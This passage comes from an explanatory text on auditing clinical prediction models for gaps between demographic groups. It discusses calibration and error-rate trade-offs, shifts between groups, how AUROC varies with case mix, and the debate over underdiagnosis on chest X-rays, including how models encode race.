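If cohorts share a labelling practice, adding more of them can make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose doctors at three hospitals fail to record many of group B's harder cases, as in the earlier example of missing diagnoses, and all three hospitals show the same false gap of 13 points in sensitivity. With a standard error of 3 points each, a meta-analysis would put the average gap at 13 points with an interval of about 10 to 16, which is narrower than any one hospital's.

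Referral patterns can recur in the same way. If group B's mild cases rarely reach a specialist anywhere in the country, every specialist clinic will see the same misleading mix of patients. Social causes can affect all hospitals, not only specialist clinics. If one group often delays seeing a doctor because of the cost, and its patients therefore arrive at every hospital with more advanced disease, a model that detects advanced disease more easily will have higher sensitivity for that group in every cohort.

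Rosenbaum (2001), in *Replicating effects and biases*, points out that the same hidden bias can occur in study after study of a treatment, so repetition alone doesn't remove it. Rosenbaum recommends varying the reasons people do or don't get the treatment, so that a bias in one study is unlikely to appear in the next. For an audit, this means choosing cohorts that differ in how patients arrive and who makes the diagnosis. If a gap appears both in hospital records and in a volunteer study where a panel examines everyone, missing diagnoses in the hospital records are a less likely explanation. Finding the gap again in UK Biobank is therefore more informative than finding it again in a second set of American health records.

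*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) shows how mixed the evidence can be. The team tested a model that predicts death in hospital, trained on intensive-care patients in Boston, on patients at Stanford. In Boston, the model ranked Black patients by risk less accurately than White patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, less accurately than those with private insurance. At Stanford, the gap for Black patients recurred, but the insurance gap disappeared. When the team retrained the model on Stanford data, both gaps were present.

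If the recurring gap for Black patients isn't due to chance, its explanation can't be specific to Boston. But the Stanford data had only 354 intensive-care stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death, so the estimate of how well the model ranks these patients by risk is imprecise. The gap also returned after retraining, so the original Boston training data can't be the whole explanation. Both hospitals may have recorded less useful information about Black patients, or these patients' illnesses may have been harder to predict from the available measurements, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

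### If a gap appears only once, is the model innocent?

A model can have the same weakness in every cohort but show a gap only where the groups differ in the feature that triggers it. A gap in just one cohort therefore doesn't establish that the problem lies in that cohort.

Suppose the invented classifier has learned to treat the mark of a portable scanner as a sign of disease. It detects disease in 90% of ill patients whose scans have the mark and 60% of those whose scans don't, whatever their sex. At one hospital, two-thirds of ill men and one-third of ill women have portable scans, so sensitivity is 80% for men and 70% for women. At another, half of each group have portable scans, so sensitivity is 75% for both. The classifier relies on the mark at both hospitals, but only the first shows a gap between the sexes. If the second hospital started using its portable scanner mostly for men,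 a gap would appear there too.

A gap may exist in both cohorts even when it is statistically significant in only one. If one hospital has a gap of 9 points and another a gap of 4, each with a standard error of 3, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of 4.2, which could easily be due to chance. To claim that a gap is confined to one hospital, auditors need to test that difference directly, which usually requires more patients.

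### Shared patients and familiar test data

Cohorts that overlap provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose two cohorts each measure a gap with a standard error of 3 points. The average of the two estimates has a standard error of 2.1 points if the cohorts are independent and 2.6 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the cohorts contain exactly the same patients, the standard error is still 3.

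Patients who appear in more than one cohort are hard to find when the datasets are anonymised. A person may move between two hospitals, or two public collections may draw on the same archive. Two of the five external collections in Yang's study come from Bethesda, Maryland, so they could share patients. Because Explorys is also anonymised, outsiders can't easily check whether it shares patients with Mass General Brigham.

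The same hospital can also appear in many papers. Yang, Röösli, Schrouff and Lotfinia, each with colleagues, used data from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, as did the study that compared broad and narrow racial categories. These studies cover different departments and years, but a gap that appeared in all of them might still reflect how that hospital selects patients and keeps records.

Public test data cause a further problem if developers have already used them for training. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the test images in their chest X-ray study with the list of training images that comes with RAD-DINO, one of their encoders. The list contained 114,625 of their 125,992 test images, including every one from Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health. The encoder had not seen the diagnoses, but it had learned from the images, so it might represent them better than images from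 a new hospital. That advantage could be larger for some groups than others. The team therefore repeated some of its tests without RAD-DINO or another encoder whose training data included the same collections. Gupta and colleagues built all their classifiers on RAD-DINO.

An auditor can run the same check only if the developer publishes a list of training images. Without one, scans made after the model was finished are a safer test, although the training data may still include earlier scans of the same patients.

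## Gaps that the best possible model would still show

Even a gap that recurs in every cohort, with sound records and plenty of patients, may not come from a defect in the model. Suppose the invented classifier predicts risk perfectly. In every group, exactly 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% are ill, and half of those with a predicted risk of 50% are. The inputs contain nothing that could further distinguish patients with the same predicted risk. The clinic flags everyone with a risk of 30% or more.

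| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk | 500, of whom 50 are ill | 800, of whom 80 are ill |
| Patients at 50% risk | 500, of whom 250 are ill | 200, of whom 100 are ill |
| Sensitivity | 250 of 300 (83%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| False positive rate | 250 of 700 (36%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |

The 28-point gap in sensitivity comes entirely from differences in patients' risks between the groups. The model misses only the ill patients who had a 10% risk, and they make up 80 of the 180 ill patients in group B but only 50 of the 300 in group A. A shift in scores doesn't contribute to the gap, since a score of 50% corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

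To make the sensitivities match at 83%, the clinic would also have to flag 500 of the 800 people in group B at 10% risk, chosen at random. That would find 50 more cases and add 450 false alarms. This is nine false alarms per extra case, while a 30% threshold implies that the clinic accepts at most 2.3. The false positive rate in group B would rise to 67%, almost twice group A's.

### Separation and sufficiency

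Separation requires patients with the same true diagnosis to have the same distribution of scores in every group, so that at any threshold, sensitivity is the same across groups and so is the false positive rate. Sufficiency requires patients with the same score to have the disease equally often in every group. The best possible model satisfies sufficiency but can violate separation.

Sufficiency is a slightly weaker condition than calibration in every group. If 20% of patients with a score of 30% are ill in each of two groups, calibration fails, but sufficiency can still hold because the score is wrong by the same amount in both.

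A calibrated score can also be nearly useless. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a model that gives every patient their group's overall disease frequency would be perfectly calibrated. In the example, everyone in group A would score 30% and everyone in group B 18%, so the clinic would flag all of group A and send all of group B home, including the 180 who are ill. Petersen and colleagues therefore want a risk score's calibration and its ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones to be similar in every group.

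### When the two criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for ill patients across groups, and the same average score for healthy patients across groups. They prove that a model can meet all three only if the groups have the same disease frequency or the inputs allow perfect prediction, with a score of 100% for every ill patient and 0% for every healthy one.

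The reason is simple arithmetic. Let π be the share of a group that is ill, y the average score of its ill patients and x the average score of its healthy patients. In a calibrated model, the average score of the whole group equals its disease frequency:

πy + (1 − π)x = π, and therefore x/(1 − y) = π/(1 − π)

If two groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same π. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1 and the fraction on the left is undefined. In the opening example, ill patients have an average score of 43% in group A and 32% in group B, while healthy patients average 24% in group A and 15% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a model can meet all three conditions even approximately only if disease frequencies are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

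Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts, where PPV is positive predictive value:

false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

With a PPV of 50% in both groups, the false positive rate is 0.43 times the sensitivity in group A and 0.22 times the sensitivity in group B. If the sensitivities are equal, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms.

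Chouldechova studied COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in Chouldechova's data reoffended, and with that difference, equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

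These results apply when both criteria concern the scores or both concern the verdicts. Petersen and colleagues explain that a calibrated score can still lead to verdicts with equal error rates. Suppose groups C and D have 800 patients each. In group C, 400 patients have a 75% risk and 400 have a 25% risk. In group D, 300 have a 50% risk and 500 have a 10% risk. Half of group C is ill, compared with a quarter of group D, but a threshold of 30% gives both groups a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%.

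The drawback is that a positive result means a 75% chance of disease in group C and 50% in group D. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which studies when calibrated scores can lead to equal error rates, notes this drawback and adds that equalising error rates will generally mean departing from the most accurate decisions. An auditor who finds unequal error rates therefore can't explain them by disease frequency alone, because they also depend on how risk is spread within each group.

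### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues ask which gaps remain when a model is as good as its inputs allow. For each patient, their optimal model predicts the true frequency of disease among people with the same inputs. They consider versions with and without the patient's group as an input, and four simple ways groups can differ.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between groups, but the same inputs carry the same risk in every group. For example, men in a region may have smoked more than women, while a man and a woman with the same smoking history are equally likely to develop lung cancer. The opening example is also a case of covariate shift. The optimal model satisfies sufficiency whether or not sex is an input, but its error rates will usually differ between men and women.

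In outcome shift, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but people with the same inputs have different risks depending on their group. For example, two groups might have identical smoking histories, but many people in one group worked with asbestos, which the model has no data on. Without group as an input, the optimal model underestimates risk in the exposed group and overestimates it in the other. Adding group corrects this, much as including ethnicity did in the British diabetes model.

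Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Suppose an eye disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and the two groups are equally large. A sign on the photograph appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at any age. If the model uses only the photograph, every patient with the sign scores 50%. At a threshold of 40%, sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so separation holds. But the real risk for a patient with the sign is 63% in the older group and 31% in the younger one. Adding age as an input corrects the scores, which puts every younger patient below the threshold and reduces sensitivity in that group from 80% to zero.

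In presentation shift, a disease is equally common in both groups but looks different in each. A rash, for instance, may look less red on dark skin, so a model that uses only redness would give the same score to patients with different risks. Adding skin tone as an input would correct the scores, but the error rates would still differ if redness is less informative on dark skin.

The table shows which criteria the optimal model is certain to meet:

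| Difference between groups | Sufficiency without group as an input | Sufficiency with group as an input | Separation without group as an input | Separation with group as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

"No" means only that there is no guarantee. Error rates can still be equal by coincidence, as in groups C and D. Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once, and the results are then the same as for outcome shift.

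Leaving a patient's group out of the inputs matters less if the other inputs reveal it. If a scan makes a patient's race almost unmistakable, the optimal model makes nearly the same predictions with or without race as a separate input, and satisfies sufficiency either way.

### What selection changes

The table applies when the data represent the target population. Pfohl and colleagues also examine the case where developers fit an optimal model to selected patients and a clinic then uses it for everyone. If selection depends only on the model's inputs, on group or on both, a model that includes group as an input remains calibrated. For example, a model fitted at a clinic that sees mostly patients with severe symptoms would remain calibrated if its inputs included group and those symptoms.

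Selection that depends on the disease itself does more damage. In one simulation, the data included 80% of ill people and 40% of healthy people, which doubled the odds of disease in the data. A person from any group with a true risk of 20% would then get a score of 33%, so calibration fails but sufficiency still holds.

Another simulation included 80% of healthy people in both groups, but only 50% of ill people in one group and 25% in the other. Someone with a true risk of 50% would get a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second, so sufficiency would fail too. Both scores would appear perfectly calibrated in an audit on the same selected data.

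Separation is even harder to guarantee. The optimal model is certain to satisfy it in the target population only under label shift, and only if neither selection nor the model uses group membership.

### Controlled evaluation

Auditors may suspect that a known difference between groups, such as smoking history, accounts for a gap. To check this with Pfohl and colleagues' controlled evaluation, they reweight the whole population to match one group on that variable. If the model performs the same on the reweighted population as on the group itself, the variable accounts for the difference between the model's performance on that group and on everyone else.

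In the opening example, suppose that people with a certain risk factor have a 50% risk and everyone else has a 10% risk. Sensitivity is 350 of 480, or 73%, in the two groups combined, and 56% in group B. The calculation for group B has three steps:

1. Give each person a weight equal to the share of people with the same risk-factor status who belong to group B. This is 200/700 for people with the factor and 800/1,300 for people without it.
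2. Recalculate sensitivity. The 350 ill people with the factor now count as 100, and the 130 ill people without it count as 80, so sensitivity is 100 of 180, or 56%.
3. Subtract this from group B's own sensitivity. The difference is zero, so the risk factor accounts for the whole 17-point shortfall.

Matching on disease frequency instead would leave sensitivity at 73%, because every ill person would get the same weight. The weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1, whereas methods that divide by a small probability can give a few patients very large weights.

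The right variable to match on depends on how the groups differ. If the model doesn't take group as an input, matching on the inputs removes the gap under covariate shift and matching on the true diagnosis removes it under label shift, but neither is enough under outcome or presentation shift. Matching on the score removes the gap for any optimal model that takes group as an input, and it also tests sufficiency.

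Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of shift, training models on 50,000 people and testing them on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Adding group as an input improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the other inputs already revealed the group. It often raised sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse, but net benefit improved. An auditor who checked only sensitivity could therefore conclude that the model had become worse when it had improved.

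These simulations are more a check on the mathematics than evidence about medicine, because each simulated person had only one input and the researchers knew exactly how the groups differed. The researchers also tried the method on Californian census data, where the inputs explained racial and ethnic differences in performance better for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

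A bad model can also show a difference of zero after reweighting. Pfohl and colleagues warn that controlled evaluation may not distinguish errors caused by poor fit from errors that even the optimal model would make. Suppose the classifier had its risks backwards, scoring people with the risk factor at 10% and everyone else at 50%. Sensitivity would be 17% in group A and 44% in group B. Reweighting the population to match group B would also give 44%, so the risk factor would again account for the whole difference, even though the model would do worse than guessing.

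A more realistic case is a model that detects mild disease poorly because its training data contained few mild cases. If mild disease is more common in one group, matching patients on severity could remove the gap between groups, even though the developers could have reduced it by training on more mild cases.

### Why AUROC can fall with age

AUROC depends on how much patients' risks differ, as well as on how well the model predicts them. Suppose that among 1,000 younger people, 900 have a 2% risk of a disease and 100 have a 20% risk. Among 1,000 older people, half have a 20% risk and half have a 30% risk. With perfectly accurate risks, AUROC is 0.72 for the younger group and 0.57 for the older one, counting ties as half. The older group's risks are more alike, so even the best model ranks people with the disease above people without it less often.

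Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula for a single predictor that follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation among ill and healthy people:

AUROC = Φ(σβ/√2)

Here σ is that standard deviation, and β is the increase in the log-odds of disease for each unit of the predictor. If σβ is 1, AUROC is 0.76. If the predictor has the same effect but varies half as much, AUROC falls to 0.64.

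The AUROC of heart-risk models tends to be higher where ages vary more. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis of several studies in which AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. The meta-analysis *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* found the same tendency, and also found that AUROC tended to be lower where people were older on average.

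Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, tested a model on 494,865 British women. Its c-statistic fell from 0.763 at ages 25 to 44 to 0.616 at ages 75 to 84, although calibration in older women was excellent. The c-statistic for all women was 0.864, higher than in any age band, because much of the model's success came from ranking older women as higher risk than younger ones.

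A similar fall in AUROC can accompany a real defect. *External validation of the QLifetime cardiovascular risk prediction tool* (Livingstone, Morales and colleagues, 2023) reported that the c-statistic for women fell from 0.714 at ages 30 to 44 to 0.578 at ages 75 to 84. The tool also substantially underestimated risk in the oldest group. Only the calibration results distinguish this case from a fall that the best possible model would still show.

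*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how to calculate the AUROC a model would be expected to have if its predicted risks were correct. Analysts randomly label each patient "ill" or "healthy", using the patient's predicted risk as the probability of "ill", and compute AUROC from these simulated diagnoses. They repeat this at least 100 times and average the results. If the observed AUROC is well below this average, the predictions fit poorly.

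In simulations, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 in a new population where the predictor varied less. The benchmark was also about 0.88, so case mix explained the fall. In another population, the predictor varied more but had a weaker effect. AUROC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark rose to 0.96, so the stable AUROC hid the predictor's weaker effect. The benchmark can't show whether better inputs or a better model would separate patients further, because it takes the spread of the predicted risks as given.

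### Does a diabetes model fail older people?

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Pall, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 15,685 participants in an American health survey and tested on 1,285,783 people from a telephone survey. The model uses eight facts that need no blood test, including age, body mass index and physical activity. Its AUROC was 0.742 for people under 40, 0.728 for those aged 40 to 59 and 0.607 for those aged 60 or over. The researchers call this "severe bias" against older people, who have the highest risk of diabetes.

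The fall in AUROC is large and, with so many people, can't be due to chance, but it doesn't establish bias. Age was the model's most important input, and comparing people only within an age band removes much of its contribution. By Austin and Steyerberg's formula, accurate predictions would give these AUROCs if the log-odds of diabetes had a standard deviation of about 0.92 in the youngest band and 0.38 in the oldest. A person one standard deviation above average would then have about 2.5 times the average odds in the youngest band, but only 1.5 times in the oldest. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* also uses this formula to estimate the spread of risk from published AUROCs.

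Such a narrow spread is possible but not obvious, because weight and physical activity also vary among older people. For the spread to be this narrow, these factors would probably have to matter less after 60. That may be true, or the model may have missed how they affect risk at that age. Calibration by age could help distinguish these explanations, but Pall and colleagues report calibration only for everyone together. The model overestimated risk for the tenth it ranked riskiest, giving them a probability above 50% when only 40% to 45% reported diabetes. If many of these people were over 60, the model may well have a defect in that group.

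The auditors could plot calibration for each band and calculate Nieboer's benchmark. They could also train a new model only on older people, using the same inputs, and test it on other people in that age group. If its AUROC were clearly above 0.607, part of the fall would be avoidable. Petersen and colleagues note that common measures of calibration error are biased in a way that depends on sample size, so the auditors should choose the measure carefully when comparing calibration. The reference standard is also uncertain, because the telephone survey recorded only diagnoses that people reported and so counted undiagnosed diabetes as no diabetes.

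A low AUROC also doesn't show that older people would miss out on care. Pall and colleagues put diabetes prevalence among the elderly at nearly 25% to 30% and consider screening thresholds from 10% to about 18%. A clinic using those thresholds might refer most older people for a blood test, however poorly the model ranked them. The main harm could then be unnecessary tests rather than missed cases. Pall and colleagues don't report sensitivity or false positive rates by age, which would be needed to check this.

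The comparison between the sexes also needs checking. The paper reports no significant difference between men (0.723) and women (0.712) (p = 0.142), but its confidence intervals extend only 0.002 either side of each figure, which would make the difference highly significant. At least one of these results must be wrong.

### When differences in risk come from injustice

An accurate model can still perpetuate injustice if injustice helped create the risks it predicts. Pfohl and colleagues note that unequal social conditions contribute to health differences between racial and ethnic groups.

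The effect of accurate predictions on patients depends on how a hospital uses them. Suppose people in one district have more lung disease because of pollution from a factory. If a high score leads to earlier treatment, accurate predictions direct more help to the people harmed by the pollution. But if the hospital gives scarce treatment to the patients with the best predicted survival, accurate predictions give those same people lower priority.

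Pfohl and colleagues limit their analysis to settings where accurate prediction serves the fairness goal. They say this can be justified when the optimal risk estimate rises and falls with the benefit of treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who qualifies. When treatment is scarce, allocating it by even a calibrated score can have results that some would call unfair. In the opening example, group B has 38% of the ill patients but only 29% of the patients whom the clinic flags.

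The label may also reflect injustice. Even if the American algorithm had predicted medical costs perfectly, it would have reproduced the difference in spending between equally ill Black and White patients.

The best possible model is only the best for a given set of inputs, and a hospital can change those inputs. Suppose a further test could divide the 800 people in group B with a 10% risk into 160 with a 40% risk and 640 with a 2.5% risk. The clinic would then flag 164 of the group's 180 ill patients, raising sensitivity from 56% to 91%. The false positive rate would double to 24%, but every extra patient flagged would have a risk above the clinic's threshold. If doctors had been ordering that test less often for group B, the hospital could have avoided the original gap by ordering it more often, although no model could have avoided it without the results.

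## Finding the cause of a gap

A causal claim about a gap is a prediction that changing some specific thing would change the gap. Measuring the gap doesn't show what would change it. One causal claim is that the gap in sensitivity would have been smaller if doctors had ordered the further test more often for group B. Another is that the classifier missed more women at Hospital A because its developers trained it on few women. This implies that a model trained on more women, with everything else unchanged, would have a smaller gap.

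A remedy aimed at the wrong cause may not close the gap. If women at Hospital A are more often scanned on an old machine, for example, training on more women might change little, while replacing the machine could close the gap. Counting how often researchers blame each cause doesn't identify the cause of a particular gap. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) sorted the instances of bias in its studies by source and put 38% under data representation and 19% under labels. According to the review, these figures measure how often studies report each source, not how much of the observed gaps each one causes.

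### Can race cause an error?

Attributing a model's error to race doesn't identify anything that could be changed, because a patient's race could be connected to the error in many ways. The model may take race as an input, as the CHARGE-AF heart score does. Skin tone may alter how a rash looks in a photograph. Discrimination may delay a patient's first visit, so that the disease is more advanced by then. Doctors may also have overlooked the disease in the patients whose records trained the model. Removing race from the inputs would test only the first of these possibilities.

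Sex is also too broad to test as the cause of a gap, but a specific pathway can be tested. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) investigates one for chest X-rays, in which breast tissue leaves the lungs behind it underexposed. Researchers can check this by changing the images.

Scholars disagree about whether race can be a cause. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause must be something people could in principle manipulate. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how a model would have scored the same patient with a different race, because the patient's ancestry, neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others might all have been different too.

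Others reply that researchers can manipulate parts of race. For example, they can show doctors case notes that differ only in the patient's stated race, so any difference in diagnosis is an effect of perceived race. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 treating race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, neighbourhood and social status, and studying those that can change. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that race partly consists of these social facts, so an experiment that varies one and holds the rest fixed doesn't isolate the effect of race.

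An auditor can test a pathway without settling this dispute, since both sides can agree that an old scanner or a missed diagnosis has effects. But Kohler-Hausmann's objection is a useful warning. If one group has older scanners, later diagnoses and less complete records because its hospitals have less money, an audit that lists these as three separate technical faults misses their common cause.

### Rival causes and how to separate them

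The table gives common causes of a gap, with the evidence that would distinguish them:

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Test that separates it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training patients from one group | The model ranks that group's patients less well | Retrain with more patients from the group and the same total | Collect more data from the group |
| Shortcut | Errors cluster in ill patients without the shortcut feature and healthy patients with it | Retrain after weakening the link between the feature and the disease | Break the link in the training data |
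| Image acquisition | The gap shrinks among images from the same machine and angle | Take images of the same patients in both ways | Standardise the imaging, or set a threshold for each type of image |
| Label error | The gap changes when better diagnoses replace the recorded ones | Ask blinded experts to re-read cases, or test a random sample | Correct the labels, then retrain |
| Case mix | The gap shrinks among patients with equally severe disease | Match or reweight the test patients | Add better inputs, or train on more of the hard cases |
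| Shared threshold | AUROC is equal, but one group has more missed cases and fewer false alarms | Check calibration in each group | Recalibrate, or set a threshold for each group |

These causes can occur together, and one can produce the pattern expected of another. A shared threshold creates a gap in error rates only if something, such as the scanner, the case mix or the labels, has shifted one group's scores. Changing the threshold may then close the gap without removing the cause of the shift. A failed remedy can also help rule out a cause. When Lotfinia and colleagues balanced the racial mix of the images used to train their encoders, the gap in false positive rates did not shrink, so imbalance at that stage was probably not the main cause.

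### The chest X-ray dispute

The best-known argument over the cause of a gap is about missed disease on chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections, separately and together: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). Each image had labels for findings such as fluid around the lungs, or the label "no finding" if it had none.

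The team defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded finding whom the model labelled "no finding". They used one threshold for all groups, chosen to maximise F1, and averaged the results of five training runs. In the Boston collection, the only one with data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women.

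Women and younger patients also had the highest rates at Stanford and in the combined data. In the National Institutes of Health collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The Institutes' hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and few patients in the collection were over 80.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have increased both, so the models must be selectively calling these patients healthy. This is good evidence against random noise, but a shift in scores at a shared threshold produces the same pattern, as the invented groups A and B showed, and that shift could have several causes. The study established that models with good average performance missed recorded disease more often in several under-served groups. A later paper, *Demographic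 bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), reports that a newer kind of model has similar gaps on the Boston images. That model's underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

### The objections and the reply

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study's design could not show why the rates differed or, in some circumstances, even whether a model was biased. They did not argue that the models were fair.

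Their first objection is that the groups differed in age and in how often they had disease. At Stanford, 7% to 9% of the images of White, Asian and Black women over 40 had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the share was 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. When groups differ this much, Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates even if the same signs on an X-ray mean the same disease in everyone. In that case, developers could reduce the gap by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds.

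Their second objection concerns the labels. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, the same mistakes would be in both the training and the test data, because the team had split each collection at random. In the earlier example of missing diagnoses, doctors recorded 30 of group B's 100 ill patients as healthy. One model might detect every ill patient, while another learns from the doctors' records to miss the same 30. Neither flags anyone who is really healthy. Judged by the records, the first model appears to raise 30 false alarms among group B's 930 supposedly healthy patients. An audit would therefore favour the second model, which looks perfect in both groups even though it misses 30 ill people.

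This shows that testing a model on biased records can't establish that the model is unbiased, but it doesn't explain the 2021 results well. An accurate model tested on such records would appear to overdiagnose the under-served group, but the models in the study appeared to overdiagnose those groups less. The objection about age and disease fits those results better.

Ordinary errors by the software that extracted the labels add further uncertainty. Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 of only 0.76 for Stanford's "no finding" labels measured against radiologists' own. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by the group behind the 2021 study, had already raised the problem, calling such labels "silver" at best.

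Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*, in *Nature Medicine*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both critiques in a single reply there. In their original paper, they had already conceded that the labels might contain the bias that the models showed, and that nobody had tested the labelling software in different groups. They had also argued that even if a model missed more cases in one group because the disease was less common there, members of that group would still be at a disadvantage.

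That is right for patients, since a missed case is harmful whatever the reason, but a hospital needs to know the reason to decide what to fix. If age and disease mix explain the gap, a new threshold might be enough. But if doctors mislabelled the images, Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling them is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

### What resampling the test patients showed

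The objection about age and disease can be tested. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained similar models on the Stanford and Boston images. They set each threshold so that 20% of all patients with a finding were called "no finding". Then, without changing the models, they built new test sets by drawing images with replacement so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease frequencies.

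| Patients with a finding whom the model called "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Stanford, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Boston, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Boston, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The gap between Black and White patients disappeared at Stanford and fell from 6 points to 1 in Boston. Black patients were on average five to eight years younger at Stanford and two to five years younger in Boston. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences in age and disease.

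The team also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients. The Boston model underdiagnosed 23% of Stanford's Black patients, and the Stanford model underdiagnosed 25% of Boston's. Both rates matched those of the local models, so the gap is unlikely to come from something peculiar to one hospital's training data. It could still come from a fault common to both sets of labels, because swapping the models would not remove it.

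Resampling can't correct a wrong diagnosis. And if Black patients are underdiagnosed more partly because they are younger, that still leaves unexplained why the models miss more disease in younger patients. Younger patients' findings may be harder to see. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noticed that the missed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A hospital with Boston's original mix of patients would also continue to underdiagnose its Black patients at a higher rate.

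The gap in detecting fluid around the lungs remained after resampling. Among patients with the condition, the Stanford model detected it in 71% of Black and 77% of White patients before resampling, and in 72% and 78% afterwards. In Boston, the figures were 79% and 84% before, and 80% and 85% after. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting this condition in Black patients. The Stanford results support this more strongly, with an AUROC after resampling of 0.85 for Black and 0.87 for White patients. In Boston it was 0.90 and 0.89, and the model also produced fewer false alarms among Black patients, which looks more like a shift in scores than a failure to recognise the disease.

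The resampled results also look more precise than they are. For Asian patients in Boston, the 95% interval for the underdiagnosis rate shrank from 15–19% to 18–19%, although the team had added no new patients.

### X-ray views

William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) examined how staff take and process the images as another possible cause of the gap in the Boston and Stanford data. In a frontal X-ray, the beam can pass through the chest from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with a portable machine at the bedside if the patient is too ill to stand. Lotter found that such technical differences influenced models' predictions of race. Adjusting the disease model separately for each of these views, without using anyone's race, reduced the underdiagnosis gap.

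The gap shrank after that adjustment, which changed only the views, and this suggests that the views contribute to the gap. But patients who need a bedside X-ray are generally sicker, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the image from the effect of illness. Views also aren't the whole explanation, because most of the models Lotfinia and colleagues tested still had a racial gap among patients of similar age with the same view.

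### Why a model that encodes race need not use it

Much of the concern about these gaps comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), which showed that neural networks can identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. Radiologists apparently can't do this. The team could also recover race from the internal representations of models trained only to detect disease. Such a model could use race as a shortcut, for example by giving lower scores to a group with fewer diagnoses in its training data.

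Whether it does so depends on the model's last step. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features. Its final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score. Suppose there are only two features, where d measures signs of disease and r measures something that differs between racial groups:

feature 1 = d + r

feature 2 = d − r

If the final layer adds the two features, the score is 2d, so the model doesn't use race (r) to compute it. The features still encode race, because a researcher can attach a new final layer that subtracts one from the other and get 2r, which reveals race perfectly.

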